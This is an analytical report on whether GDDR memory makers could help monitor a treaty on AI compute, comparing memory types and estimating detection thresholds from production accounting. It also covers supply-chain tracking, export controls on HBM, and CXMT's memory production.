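The largest gain from using LPDDR is capacity. Intel's own LPDDR card has 160 GB, and its partners can build versions with up to 480 GB using 24 GB packages. Sixteen 3 GB GDDR7 chips hold 48 GB. Letting two chips share each group of 32 lines doubles that to 96 GB, which is still a fifth of the LPDDR card's maximum.

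Intel claims that one card can run a model with 300 billion parameters, according to TechRadar's *‘Put every prompt in its place’*. At one byte per parameter, that model takes up 300 GB, which fits on one 480 GB card but needs four GDDR7 cards with 96 GB each. The single LPDDR card would be slow, though. If the model uses all its weights for every token, the card needs

300 GB / 1,500 GB/s = 0.2 seconds

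to read them, so one user would get at most five tokens per second. Four GDDR7 cards, each reading a quarter of the weights, would need about 42 milliseconds, not counting the time to exchange data between cards. They'd be almost five times as fast, but the builder would need four processors instead of one.

Software can reduce the penalty of lower memory bandwidth. Mixture-of-experts models read fewer weights per token, and an operator who serves many users at once can use one reading of the weights for all of them. HotHardware reports that Intel also suggests speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the guesses are good, a single reading of the large model's weights yields several tokens.

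LPDDR's capacity is a drawback for someone trying to stay below a treaty's limits. Three D-Series cards with 480 GB each would exceed the 1,280 GB limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but it would take 14 GDDR7 cards with 96 GB each.

### What designers have chosen

Published products show both choices, although three of the four in this table were not yet on general sale by November 2026.

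| Product | Memory | Intended use | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | GDDR7 | Workstations, including AI work | On sale by February 2026 |
| NVIDIA Rubin CPX | 128 GB of GDDR7 as announced, HBM4 according to a later forecast | Inference (prefill only) | Unreleased, possibly due in early 2027 |
| Intel GPU D-Series | 160 to 480 GB of LPDDR5X | Inference | Customers had samples in October 2026 |
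| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB of LPDDR | Inference | Selected customers could try it in November 2026 |

The RTX PRO 6000 is the best evidence that builders want GDDR7, because they can buy the card. Tom's Hardware describes it as a workstation card with 3 GB memory chips. Owners can use it for training or inference as well as graphics.

The Rubin CPX once looked like a stronger case, because NVIDIA designed it for AI data centres. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) explained that its design favoured arithmetic over memory bandwidth because it handled only prefill. NVIDIA left the CPX out of the plans it presented at its GTC conference in March 2026. PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light* cited a Korean report that suppliers had received no orders for its circuit boards or memory. NVIDIA told reporters that it had postponed the CPX to a later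 generation, not cancelled it.

The supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo has since forecast a release in the first quarter of 2027, with HBM4 instead of GDDR7, according to Hardwareluxx's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* (2026). NVIDIA doesn't appear to have confirmed this. If Kuo is right, NVIDIA found a use for slower memory but then chose to pay for HBM instead. That would weaken the argument that AI companies need GDDR, but it wouldn't strengthen the argument that they could use LPDDR.

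Intel and Qualcomm chose LPDDR for commercial reasons. According to Tom's Hardware, Intel avoids both scarce HBM and the advanced packaging that HBM requires. Qualcomm (2025) cited higher capacity and lower cost when it announced the AI200. Qualcomm says a full rack holds 43 terabytes of memory. That equals the memory on 56 cards.

Neither product has proved itself in the market. Intel was sending samples to customers in October 2026 but had set no launch date (Tom's Hardware, *Intel's Crescent Island AI accelerator officially powers new GPU D-Series products*). Qualcomm's first customer for the AI200, the Saudi company Humain, planned to install 200 megawatts of the systems starting in 2026 (Bloomberg, *Qualcomm Soars After Taking Aim at Nvidia With New AI Chips*, 2025). But Humain's first delivery was 1,024 units of the AI100, an accelerator that Qualcomm unveiled in 2019 (Ferreira, *Qualcomm's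 2019-vintage AI100 chip finally scores a major deployment*, 2026). On 17 November 2026 Qualcomm announced that selected customers could evaluate the AI200 through the cloud company Cirrascale.

Qualcomm also plans to move beyond ordinary LPDDR. Its next accelerator, the AI250, stacks memory and computing circuits together and has a target bandwidth of 133 TB/s per card. According to HotHardware's *Qualcomm Lands Meta As Major Launch Partner*, Qualcomm calls this 18 times the AI200's performance. If the comparison refers to bandwidth, an AI200 card has about 7.4 TB/s, four times as much as the GDDR7 card. Reaching that with LPDDR5X would take more than 5,500 data lines, probably spread over several processors. The 7.4 TB/s figure is too uncertain to rely on, but the plan for the AI250 suggests that Qualcomm considers LPDDR's bandwidth a limitation.

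### Whether LPDDR would be fast enough for training

Intel and Qualcomm market these accelerators for inference, while most of the proposed treaty limits apply to training. PC Gamer attributes the HBM in NVIDIA's larger chips to the bandwidth that training needs. This is a reason to doubt that LPDDR would be fast enough for training, but a slower processor also needs less data per second, so memory bandwidth is best judged relative to the processor's arithmetic speed.

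According to TechRadar, NVIDIA's eight-processor Rubin server board can perform 130 petaflops (PFLOPS, or 10^15 operations per second) with 8-bit numbers and has 130 TB/s of memory bandwidth. It can therefore perform 1,000 operations for every byte it reads. Intel's LPDDR card, with 1.3 PFLOPS and 1.5 TB/s, can perform about 870, so it has slightly more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic than NVIDIA's HBM4 board. These figures are theoretical peaks, and real training runs depend on much else, but they don't suggest that LPDDR would leave a processor of this size short of bandwidth.

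Links between processors are probably a bigger obstacle. On paper, it would take 100 of Intel's cards to match the Rubin board's arithmetic speed, and they would have to exchange results constantly during training. Mohan and Jiang show the cards communicating over PCIe, the ordinary expansion slot in servers, which carries about 128 GB/s in both directions combined. Each Rubin processor has 3 TB/s of links to its neighbours, more than twenty times as much.

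Workstation cards with GDDR generally use PCIe, as LPDDR accelerators do, so GDDR offers no advantage in linking cards, and large training runs would be difficult on either kind. The inference label on LPDDR accelerators therefore doesn't show that a hidden training project needs GDDR. Nobody seems to have published a large training run on LPDDR hardware that would settle whether it can replace GDDR for this purpose.

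### Existing hardware and new designs

The owner of a finished GDDR7 processor cannot switch it to LPDDR or GDDR6, because the memory controller and the solder points on the circuit board are built for GDDR7. If the processors still lack memory, monitors at the three makers might notice the owner buying GDDR7.

Complete graphics cards already have their memory, so the owner of ten thousand cards needs nothing further from Samsung, SK hynix or Micron. Records of new memory sales would cover processors still waiting for memory, along with repairs and upgrades, but not cards bought before the treaty.

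Designers can change memory types from one generation to the next, and both NVIDIA and Intel have done so. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA began using HBM in its data-centre processors in 2016 but kept GDDR for desktop and workstation cards. More recently, Intel went from 24 GB of GDDR6 in one of its earlier processor designs to up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X in Crescent Island, according to Mohan and Jiang.

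Intel had an earlier design to build on. According to HotHardware, the new chip's layout is similar to that of the processor in Intel's Arc Pro B70, a workstation card, and has the same number of computing cores, though Intel revised the cores substantially. Designers also don't have to develop the memory connection themselves, because the chip-design firm Innosilicon began offering a ready-made LPDDR6 interface in early 2026.

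Switching to another type of memory still takes time. Intel announced Crescent Island in 2025 and had samples with customers about a year later, but it must have begun work well before the announcement. A reasonable guess is that an experienced company would need two to three years from decision to product. If a treaty covered only GDDR at first, a builder who depended on GDDR might need that long to replace it with a new design, but a builder who already had an LPDDR design would face no such delay.

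Monitors could track Intel's and Qualcomm's accelerators at the companies that make and assemble them, whatever memory the accelerators use. Memory records matter more where a country designs and makes processors out of inspectors' sight. Such a country would need fast enough LPDDR, which CXMT appears able to supply. If Killian's count of data lines is right, the D270 needs about 9.4 Gb/s per pin, and CXMT's LPDDR5X is faster than that.

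GDDR still has some advantages. It gives a small AI chip high bandwidth over few data lines, which suits graphics cards and operators who need fast answers from models that fit in its limited capacity. A country with weak chip manufacturing might value smaller chips, because large ones are harder to make without defects. If its designers already had a working GDDR controller, they might also prefer to keep it.

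These advantages would make some builders slower to switch from GDDR, but they don't make it necessary. For large models, many operators would accept lower speed in exchange for several times the capacity, and commercial designers are already making that choice without a treaty. Monitors who tracked only GDDR could watch one convenient way to build an AI system without HBM, but they would also have to track LPDDR before treating normal GDDR records as evidence that nobody was building such a system.

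## What three suppliers could report and what they could not

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could tell inspectors how much GDDR they made and which companies bought it, but not who ended up with the graphics cards. Good accounts might expose the theft of a large batch of chips, but a hidden project that bought finished cards from shops and resellers would create no discrepancy in the makers' accounts. GDDR is still easier to account for than LPDDR or DDR, mainly because manufacturers make much less of it.

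### From wafer to graphics card

None of the three firms publishes its production records, but memory fabs work in similar ways, so it is fairly clear what each maker must know about its own production. A fab moves wafers in boxes of up to 25. Its control software gives each batch a product code, which determines the masks and the hundreds of steps that follow, so the maker knows early which wafers will become GDDR.

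The maker also knows which GDDR chip its wafers will become. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X use 2 GB GDDR6 chips, which are not interchangeable with 1 GB chips. Once a maker has committed wafers to one size, it can't get the other from them, according to 2021 market notes in TrendForce's *SK hynix to Kick off Mass Production for GDDR7 in Q4 2024* (2024).

Test machines then check every die and record which ones work. The maker cuts up the wafer, packages the good dies, tests the finished chips at full speed and sorts them by grade, after which it can simply count them.

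| Step | What the maker normally records | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers enter the fab | Number of wafers, product code, masks | How many dies will work |
| Wafer test | Good and bad dies on each wafer | Whether rejected dies are really destroyed, unless staff check |
| Packaging and final test | Finished chips by size, speed and batch | Very little |
| Shipment | Quantity, price, direct buyer, delivery address | Whether the buyer resells the chips |
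| Card assembly | Usually nothing | Which card each chip went into |
| Sale of the card | Nothing | Who uses the card and for what |

The company that buys memory chips from a supplier may not be the one that solders them onto a card. In 2021 NVIDIA required card manufacturers that bought its graphics processors to buy the memory from it too, and TrendForce reported that NVIDIA and AMD had secured the vast majority of graphics memory. A memory maker's sales records from that time would therefore have listed NVIDIA as the buyer of chips that ended up in many other companies' cards. It is unclear whether NVIDIA still sells memory this way.

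To follow the chips further, monitors would need NVIDIA's records to find the card manufacturer, the manufacturer's records to find the distributor, and the distributor's records to find the shop. After that, the only record may be a warranty registration.

Monitors also can't locate a memory chip by querying it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) describes a way to estimate an AI chip's location from how long it takes to respond to trusted servers. The method needs a processor that can respond, and it gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. For GDDR, monitors would have to locate the whole card, and most gaming cards were not designed for this.

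### The memory in 10,000 cards

Suppose a hidden project wants 10,000 graphics cards with 96 GB each. It needs

10,000 × 96 GB = 960,000 GB

or 960 terabytes, which is 320,000 chips of 3 GB. That is as much memory as 12,000 H100s hold, and 750 times what the draft by Scher and colleagues allows in an undeclared cluster.

Nobody seems to publish the world's yearly output of GDDR, though Yole Group's *Market Monitor* tracks graphics memory shipments for paying customers. There are two ways to estimate it.

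One is to count graphics processors. NVIDIA shipped about 17.4 million for desktops and notebooks in the second quarter of 2026, AMD about a million and Intel several hundred thousand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million* (2026). Together they shipped nearly 19 million. An earlier estimate, in Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* (2026), was about 20 million, up 12.2% from the first quarter. Shipments then fell 8.4% in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *JPR 数据：全球 PC GPU 出货量 2026Q3 环比下降 3.6%、同比下降 5.0%* (2026).

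If the fourth quarter resembles the third, the year's total will be about 70 million processors. At an assumed average of 10 GB each, they would need 700 million GB of memory. Adding an assumed 15 million consoles with 16 GB each brings this to about 940 million GB, excluding workstation and data-centre cards.

The other way to estimate the amount of GDDR is to take a share of all DRAM. Yole put GDDR's share for 2024 at 3%. *Total Recall* (Naji and Bilbao, 2026), a report from the investment bank William Blair, forecasts shipments of 48.5 billion GB of DRAM in 2026, which at 3% would include about 1.5 billion GB of GDDR. TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025) cites a lower estimate of 40 billion GB from the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, which would mean 1.2 billion GB of GDDR. The calculations below use 1.2 billion GB.

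LPDDR and DDR are harder to separate. Naji and Bilbao expect 44.7 billion GB of DRAM other than HBM in 2026. TechPowerUp (2023) reported that TrendForce attributed 36.8% of that year's DRAM output to mobile memory. The same share of DRAM output in 2026 would be about 18 billion GB of LPDDR, leaving about 26 billion GB of DDR.

The actual split between DDR, LPDDR and GDDR may have changed. Pant (2026), in *Forecast*, expects servers to take 38% of all DRAM bits in 2026, but that share includes HBM and LPDDR as well as DDR. TrendForce's *AI Servers Absorbing LPDRAM Capacity, Signaling Tight Supply as the New Norm* suggests that AI servers could become the largest users of LPDDR. Even if the LPDDR estimate is wrong by a third, LPDDR output is still at least ten times GDDR output.

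The hidden project would take 0.08% of a year's GDDR, or about seven hours of world production. The same amount of memory would equal 28 minutes of LPDDR production or 19 minutes of DDR production.

The project's memory would fit on about 800 wafers, or 32 full boxes. The four largest makers are expected to have capacity for about 25 million wafers a year at the end of 2026, so the average wafer yields roughly 2,000 GB. GDDR7 takes 1.7 times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as standard DRAM, according to the Commercial Times report, which suggests about 1,200 GB per GDDR7 wafer.

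### How large a loss the accounts could reveal

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they check that no plutonium is missing from a plant that processes tonnes of it. They use material accounting. For each period, they compare what the plant should contain with what they measure there:

missing amount = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Measurement errors mean that the result is rarely zero, even if nobody has taken anything. The standard error, σ, is the typical size of these chance differences. If inspectors raise an alarm whenever the missing amount exceeds 1.645σ, an honest plant will cause a false alarm in 5% of periods. For a real loss to cross that line 95% of the time, it has to be another 1.645σ larger. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore

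L ≈ 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

If a plant handled 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the standard error was 1% of that, σ would be 80 kg and L would be 264 kg. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Nuclear inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and more frequent balances, and inspectors of memory plants would probably have to do the same.

For memory, σ is output multiplied by the error rate of the accounts. No public source seems to give an error rate for any DRAM maker, so the table applies an invented rate of 0.1% to all three memory types. It treats each type's world output as one yearly account. The last column gives the error rate the accounts would need for inspectors to detect the loss of 960,000 GB.

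| Type | Estimated output in 2026 | Smallest detectable loss | The same loss in 96 GB cards | Error rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR | 1.2 billion GB | 4 million GB | 41,000 | 1 in 4,100 |
| LPDDR | 18 billion GB | 59 million GB | 620,000 | 1 in 62,000 |
| DDR | 26 billion GB | 86 million GB | 890,000 | 1 in 89,000 |

At this error rate, inspectors would miss the project whichever memory it used. To detect it, they would need accounts about four times as accurate for GDDR, which seems achievable, and 60 to 90 times as accurate for LPDDR or DDR.

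More frequent accounts would help inspectors detect smaller losses. Quarterly GDDR output is about 300 million GB, so with the same error rate, inspectors could detect a loss of about 990,000 GB in a quarter, almost exactly the size of the project. A thief could stay below that threshold by taking a quarter of the chips each quarter. Inspectors could add up the four balances, and if the errors were independent, the smallest detectable yearly loss would be about 2 million GB, half the figure in the table. If the same error recurred every quarter, adding up the balances would not bring this improvement.

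Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them one by one. After final test, the error could be close to zero. The accounting is weaker earlier, when the maker decides which dies work. If makers reported a yield of, say, 87.4% instead of 87.5% across all the world's GDDR, about 1.4 million GB would go unreported, which is more than the project needs. Inspectors would have to read the test machines' data directly, retest some of the rejected dies and watch the maker destroy the rest.

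### Why total wafer counts are not enough

These calculations assume that inspectors know which wafers became GDDR. Inspectors could not learn this from a plant's total wafer count, because that count covers several memory types.

The same wafer count can also correspond to very different amounts of memory. According to *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), a wafer on Samsung's 1c process yields about 70% more bits than one on its 1a process if the same share of dies work. A gigabyte of GDDR7 also needs 1.7 times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM. A plant making standard DRAM on 1c could therefore produce almost three times as many gigabytes as one making GDDR7 on 1a from the same number of wafers.

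Inspectors would need separate accounts for each product, covering wafers started, good and rejected dies, finished chips, stock and shipments. They would also have to check the accounts for LPDDR and DDR, because a maker could record GDDR wafers under another product code. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron together make perhaps 39 billion GB of LPDDR and DDR a year. If 0.1% of the wafers they recorded as LPDDR or DDR were really GDDR7, those wafers would yield about 23 million GB, enough for 24 such projects.

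This removes much of the benefit of GDDR's small volume unless inspectors have access to the whole plant, which would let them tell the types apart by looking at the masks or the dies. Sampling would catch a large fraud more easily than a small one. The project's 800 wafers are about 0.05% of what the three firms can process in a month, so an inspector who picked 100 of that month's wafers at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding one of them. Checking every mask change would work better than sampling.

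The list of plants can also change. Jishnu and Ansari (2026), in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*, report that Micron made a deal with Powerchip (PSMC) in Taiwan to get more DRAM capacity. How much capacity is in use varies with demand. Patel and colleagues estimate that DRAM makers have used between about 50% of their capacity in bad years and 95% in good ones, so inspectors would have many idle machines to watch in a slump.

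### Small volume or few makers

At the same error rate, monitors could detect a loss 15 times smaller with GDDR accounts than with LPDDR accounts, and about 22 times smaller than with DDR accounts. This advantage comes entirely from GDDR's smaller volume, because the calculation does not use the number of makers.

If inspectors kept a separate account for each maker, having more makers would make a theft from any one of them slightly easier to detect. With four equal firms instead of three, each would have a quarter of the output instead of a third, so a given theft from one firm would be a larger share of its account. More accounts would also produce more false alarms, but if inspectors raised the alarm threshold to keep the total number the same, the smallest theft they could detect at a single firm would still be about 23% smaller with four firms than with three.

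If each maker's account has a fixed 5% chance of a false alarm each year, three makers would produce at least one false alarm in 14% of years, and eight makers in 34%. Someone would have to investigate each alarm. Three makers also have fewer plants to inspect. Having fewer makers therefore saves staff and money, but it doesn't make a missing chip easier to detect.

Which companies make the memory matters more than how many there are, because inspectors can't draw up an account for a company that keeps them out. If CXMT kept them out, even very accurate accounts of the other LPDDR and DDR makers wouldn't fill the gap. GDDR avoids this problem as long as none of it is made in China.

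GDDR production could grow if AI companies adopted it widely. NVIDIA first planned to give each Rubin CPX processor 128 GB of GDDR7. A million such processors would need 128 million GB, more than a tenth of current GDDR output. Wide adoption would leave inspectors with more GDDR to account for and many more legitimate AI buyers to tell apart from a hidden one.

### Lawful buyers

Material accounting can detect chips that leave a plant without a record, but not chips sold to the wrong customer, such as a front company, because the books still balance after a recorded sale. To detect such a sale, monitors would have to notice something odd about the buyer.

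Supplier reports could reveal unusual purchases of loose chips. NVIDIA, AMD and the console makers buy most GDDR, so an order for 320,000 chips from an unfamiliar company would stand out. Such an order might come from a government that had designed its own AI processor and had to import the memory. A similar order for LPDDR would stand out less, because phone companies buy far more and AI server makers are now large customers too.

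A buyer could use several brokers instead. The 50,000 Samsung chips listed at Fusion Worldwide would meet nearly a sixth of the project's needs. Avellar recommends that sellers of AI chips search company filings for hidden owners before a sale, and memory makers could check brokers the same way. She adds that such checks can't provide continuing surveillance, so they would miss any later transfer of a chip.

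Finished graphics cards are much harder to report on. The industry shipped 12.5 million desktop cards in the second quarter of 2026 (Peddie, *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, 2026) and 11.2 million in the third (Peddie, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, 2026). Tom's Hardware infers that most of the second-quarter cards were meant for gamers buying from shops, because PC makers sold too few desktops to use them.

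Ten thousand cards with 96 GB each might still stand out, because they are expensive workstation models. DRAMeXchange reports that NVIDIA's 96 GB card, the RTX PRO 6000, has created less demand for GDDR7 than expected. But the project could buy 30,000 gaming cards with 32 GB each. Although this would take three times as many processors and more electricity, 30,000 cards are only 0.24% of one quarter's desktop cards, and the project could spread the purchases over a year and many resellers.

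Public sales statistics are far too coarse to reveal this. Two reports from Jon Peddie Research put the fall in desktop graphics sales in the third quarter at 9.9% and 4%. One figure may cover finished cards and the other processors, but the gap is equivalent to more than 700,000 cards.

Demand also changes for innocent reasons. In September NVIDIA launched DLSS 5, software that uses AI to improve game images. It needs about 731 MB of extra memory on the RTX 5090 at 4K resolution and could push gamers towards cards with at least 16 GB, according to TrendForce. If the average graphics processor had 1 GB more memory, yearly demand for GDDR would rise by about 70 million GB, or 73 times what the project needs.

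People can buy gaming hardware in bulk for other uses, as cryptocurrency miners did in 2021. At the height of the boom, graphics memory sold on the spot market for up to three times the contract price, and TrendForce linked the price movements to the price of ether, a cryptocurrency. The memory makers could see that demand was high, but their main customer was still NVIDIA. Patel and colleagues report that makers in the same period found it hard to tell real demand from panic orders, because worried customers ordered the same memory two or three times over.

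When the price of ether fell by more than half, miners sold large numbers of used graphics cards. A hidden project could buy such cards without creating any new order for GDDR. Peddie expects 193 million desktop graphics cards to be in use in 2030, so 30,000 would be about one in 6,400. Consoles add to the stock of GDDR, but the project would have to unsolder the chips and find processors that could use them.

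Gaming cards are likely to be harder to track than data-centre accelerators, which are expensive and have far fewer buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, or 22% of the total, Epoch AI could attribute 1.12 million only to China as a whole.

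Scher and Thiergart propose locating AI chips once, through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and then monitoring them with cameras or security features on the chips. GDDR makers could help locate the chips. Continued monitoring would have to include millions of graphics cards in people's homes, which no government is likely to accept, so a treaty would have to exempt ordinary gamers and tolerate the resulting gap in monitoring.

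### Trade secrets and competition law

The records inspectors need are among a memory maker's most valuable secrets. A customer who knew a firm's yield and wafer numbers could work out its costs and bargain harder. Outsiders pay even for estimates. Yole Group sells figures on bits per wafer and each firm's share of graphics memory, and TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) has a section on which DRAM products NVIDIA buys from three major suppliers.

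Masks and test data are even more sensitive. South Korea treats advanced DRAM technology as a national core technology and restricts its transfer abroad, so foreign inspectors would probably need special permission to examine masks or test data. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors work under confidentiality rules, and operators can sometimes cover equipment that inspectors don't need to see. Covering sensitive items would be awkward in a memory plant, because the masks that reveal the memory type also contain the design.

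Competition law also limits what the three suppliers could report, and all three have broken it before. Between about 1998 and 2002, DRAM makers fixed the prices they charged large computer manufacturers. Samsung, Hynix (now SK hynix), Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States, where Samsung paid a $300 million fine. In 2010 the European Commission fined nine producers a total of about €331 million. Micron also took part but escaped these fines by cooperating with investigators.

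Competition law restricts what rivals may learn about each other's prices, output and customers, but it doesn't stop a company from reporting to a government. A treaty body could stay within the law by collecting and storing each firm's records separately.

The small number of GDDR makers makes it harder to show other countries production totals without helping the firms coordinate. If the treaty body announced the world's output of GDDR7, Samsung could subtract its own and learn the combined output of SK hynix and Micron. For 2 GB GDDR7 chips, which only Samsung and SK hynix still make, each could work out the other's output exactly. A published total would reveal much less about any one firm if there were eight makers, as in older DDR.

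A production limit would cause more trouble than reporting. If the three firms agreed among themselves to make less GDDR, prices would rise and competition authorities would treat the agreement as a cartel. Governments would therefore have to impose the limit by law and probably set each firm's share.

### Who could compel the firms to report

South Korea could compel Samsung and SK hynix to report, and the United States could compel Micron, along with NVIDIA and AMD, which buy much of the world's GDDR. If both governments cooperated, they could compare the sales the makers report with the deliveries the largest buyers report. For a false entry to go unnoticed, the maker and the buyer would both have to report the same false figure. This is probably the best use of the fact that GDDR has so few suppliers and large buyers.

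Voluntary reporting is unlikely to be enough. During the chip shortage of 2021, the US Commerce Department asked semiconductor companies for data on their stocks, orders and customers, and hinted that it might compel them if they refused. Samsung and SK hynix replied but reportedly left out details about their customers, the information a treaty monitor would want.

Governments also need people to check the reports. Avellar writes that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, had too small a budget and outdated technology as of July 2026. She expects the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for the bureau for fiscal year 2027 to fill only part of the gap. She suggests that accredited private auditors could do some of the work, but no system for accrediting them exists yet.

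Neither South Korea nor the United States can compel most companies further along the supply chain to report. Many card manufacturers are in Taiwan, Hong Kong or mainland China, and distributors and resellers are spread around the world. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze legal, commercial or sovereignty problems, so their confidence in chip tracking doesn't extend to whether these companies would share their records.

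China could block even some of the makers' own reports. Its Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement authorities without official approval. SK hynix might therefore need Beijing's permission to hand over production records from Wuxi, including any showing that it was making no GDDR there.

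## How few suppliers helped or failed in earlier controls

Earlier controls suggest that a product with few suppliers is easier to restrict, but that those suppliers' records reveal little about supply from anyone else. Some HBM still reached China after the United States restricted exports by the three main HBM makers. Scientists discovered secret production of CFC-11, a banned gas, by measuring its concentration in the air, a method that would not work for memory chips.

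### Export controls on HBM

The American rule of December 2024 that restricted HBM exports to China is the closest precedent for monitoring GDDR, because the same three firms dominated the supply of both. *New BIS License Type C71* (2024), a US government notice, reports that the rule took effect on 2 December and that exporters had to comply with most of it by the end of the month.

The text in the Federal Register (2024) identifies HBM by its memory bandwidth density:

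density = bandwidth / area of the package or stack

The rule applies to memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, a level that every HBM stack then in production exceeded. US officials chose bandwidth density over plain bandwidth so that builders could not escape the rule by using more, smaller stacks. HBM packaged with a processor falls under separate rules for AI chips.

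GDDR is well below the threshold, so a treaty that copied this definition would not cover it. A GDDR7 chip that moves 128 GB/s from a package of about 168 square millimetres has a density of 0.8 GB/s per square millimetre, and even the fastest version in JEDEC's standard would reach 1.1.

CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* gives the threshold as 3.3, not 2. Both figures are probably right, because the rule included an exception for some older, slower HBM. According to CSIS, makers must sell such stacks directly to the final user, who is not allowed to use them for AI.

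The United States could restrict all three firms because Samsung and SK hynix make their chips with American tools, and the US government claims authority over products made with them anywhere in the world. Having few suppliers was convenient but not essential, since the same rule would have applied to eight firms if they had all depended on American tools.

It is unclear how far the three makers cut their sales to China. Huawei had bought its HBM from them, mostly from Samsung. South Korea's trade ministry expected some effect on the country's HBM makers but thought they could limit it by switching to exports the rule still allowed, according to KBS World's *Hàn Quốc ứng phó với biện pháp kiểm soát xuất khẩu*.

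Wang and colleagues report, based on conversations with people in the industry, that Chinese companies were still obtaining some HBM3, which the rule covers, through third countries in June 2026. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, an October Reuters report published in The Standard, cites two anonymous sources who said that Chinese chipmakers were using unofficial channels, where HBM could cost several times the normal price. Neither account includes figures for how much HBM got through.

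The high price suggests that the rule restricted supply, since buyers with easy access to HBM would not pay several times more for it. But HBM was scarce everywhere in 2026. Wang and colleagues think the shortage also made the three makers less willing to risk an illegal sale, because they could sell all their output to other buyers. In a slump, they might have more reason to ignore doubts about a customer.

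HBM is also more concentrated than DRAM as a whole. Counterpoint's revenue shares for the second quarter of 2026, as reported by The Standard, were 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron. These rounded figures give a concentration index of

50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913

compared with about 2,810 for all DRAM. Even so, some HBM reached buyers whom the rule was meant to exclude.

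This does not prove that treaty monitoring would fail, because the rule required licences for certain exports but did not require the makers to account for every stack or let inspectors follow stacks to their final users. Checks on final users may become stricter even without a treaty. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for South Korean chipmakers* reported in November 2026 that Samsung and SK hynix could face stricter checks on who uses their products, though Washington had announced no new restrictions by then.

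Stockpiles would be a problem for a treaty too. Wccftech reports that Samsung HBM bought before the controls helped supply Chinese chip production afterwards. Inspectors can't prevent purchases made before they arrive, but with so few makers, they could estimate the stockpile by adding up three firms' past sales.

GDDR would probably leak more easily than HBM, because most of it ends up in graphics cards and consoles that anyone can buy.

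### CXMT's progress with HBM

The December 2024 rule also gave China a stronger reason to develop its own HBM maker, though CXMT was already working on HBM before then. The table shows how CXMT's reported progress has changed.

| Date | Product | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | HBM2 | In mass production, with unknown yields |
| October 2025 | HBM3 | Samples delivered to Huawei, volume production planned for 2026 |
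| June 2026 | HBM3, eight dies high | Supply still unstable, yield about 25% |
| October 2026 | HBM3E | Samples delivered to several chip designers, yield 20 to 30% |

CXMT was further from becoming a full competitor than the first report, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*, suggested. DIGITIMES reported the HBM3 samples and cited analysts who put CXMT three to four years behind the leaders. CXMT aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026 but had not placed any orders for mass production when Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* appeared.

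The 25% yield is an estimate by Wang and colleagues. They assume that 35% of the dies on a wafer work and that 70% of the finished stacks do:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 0.25

Taller stacks fail more often because each added layer is another chance of failure. If stacking losses were independent and equally likely at each layer, a 70% success rate for eight layers would fall to about 59% for twelve, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%.

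The newer evidence is fairly consistent with this. The Standard's sources put the yield of CXMT's HBM3E at 20 to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK hynix. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3 in tests. CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months.

The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, a trial stage before customers have fully approved the product. If the tests go well, the Chinese chip designers T-Head and Cambricon could use the memory in commercial products in 2027.

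Estimates of how much capacity CXMT gives to HBM differ widely. Wang and colleagues expect 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, which would be less than 9% of the company's capacity, and 55,000 a month by the end of 2027. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relays a Korean newspaper report that CXMT was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, which would be about 70,000 wafers a month at the company's expected capacity.

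The lower estimate is more convincing because Wang and colleagues checked it against CXMT's filings, where DDR and LPDDR make up about 99% of 2025 revenue. The higher estimate might reflect a plan.

Low yields would delay a large AI project more than a small one. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT gets more than three times as many bits per wafer from ordinary DRAM as from HBM. Given CXMT's average output, this suggests at most 370 to 500 GB of HBM per wafer. The cluster with as much memory as 160 H100s would need 12,800 GB, or about 26 to 35 wafers. Even three times as many would be less than a day's share of the 5,000 wafers a month that CXMT was already using for HBM in 2025.

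### Whether GDDR now has fewer makers than HBM

GDDR7 has three makers, and the same three make HBM in volume. CXMT also makes HBM on a small scale, so GDDR now has fewer makers than HBM if small-scale production counts. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name, but nobody had publicly identified who made it.

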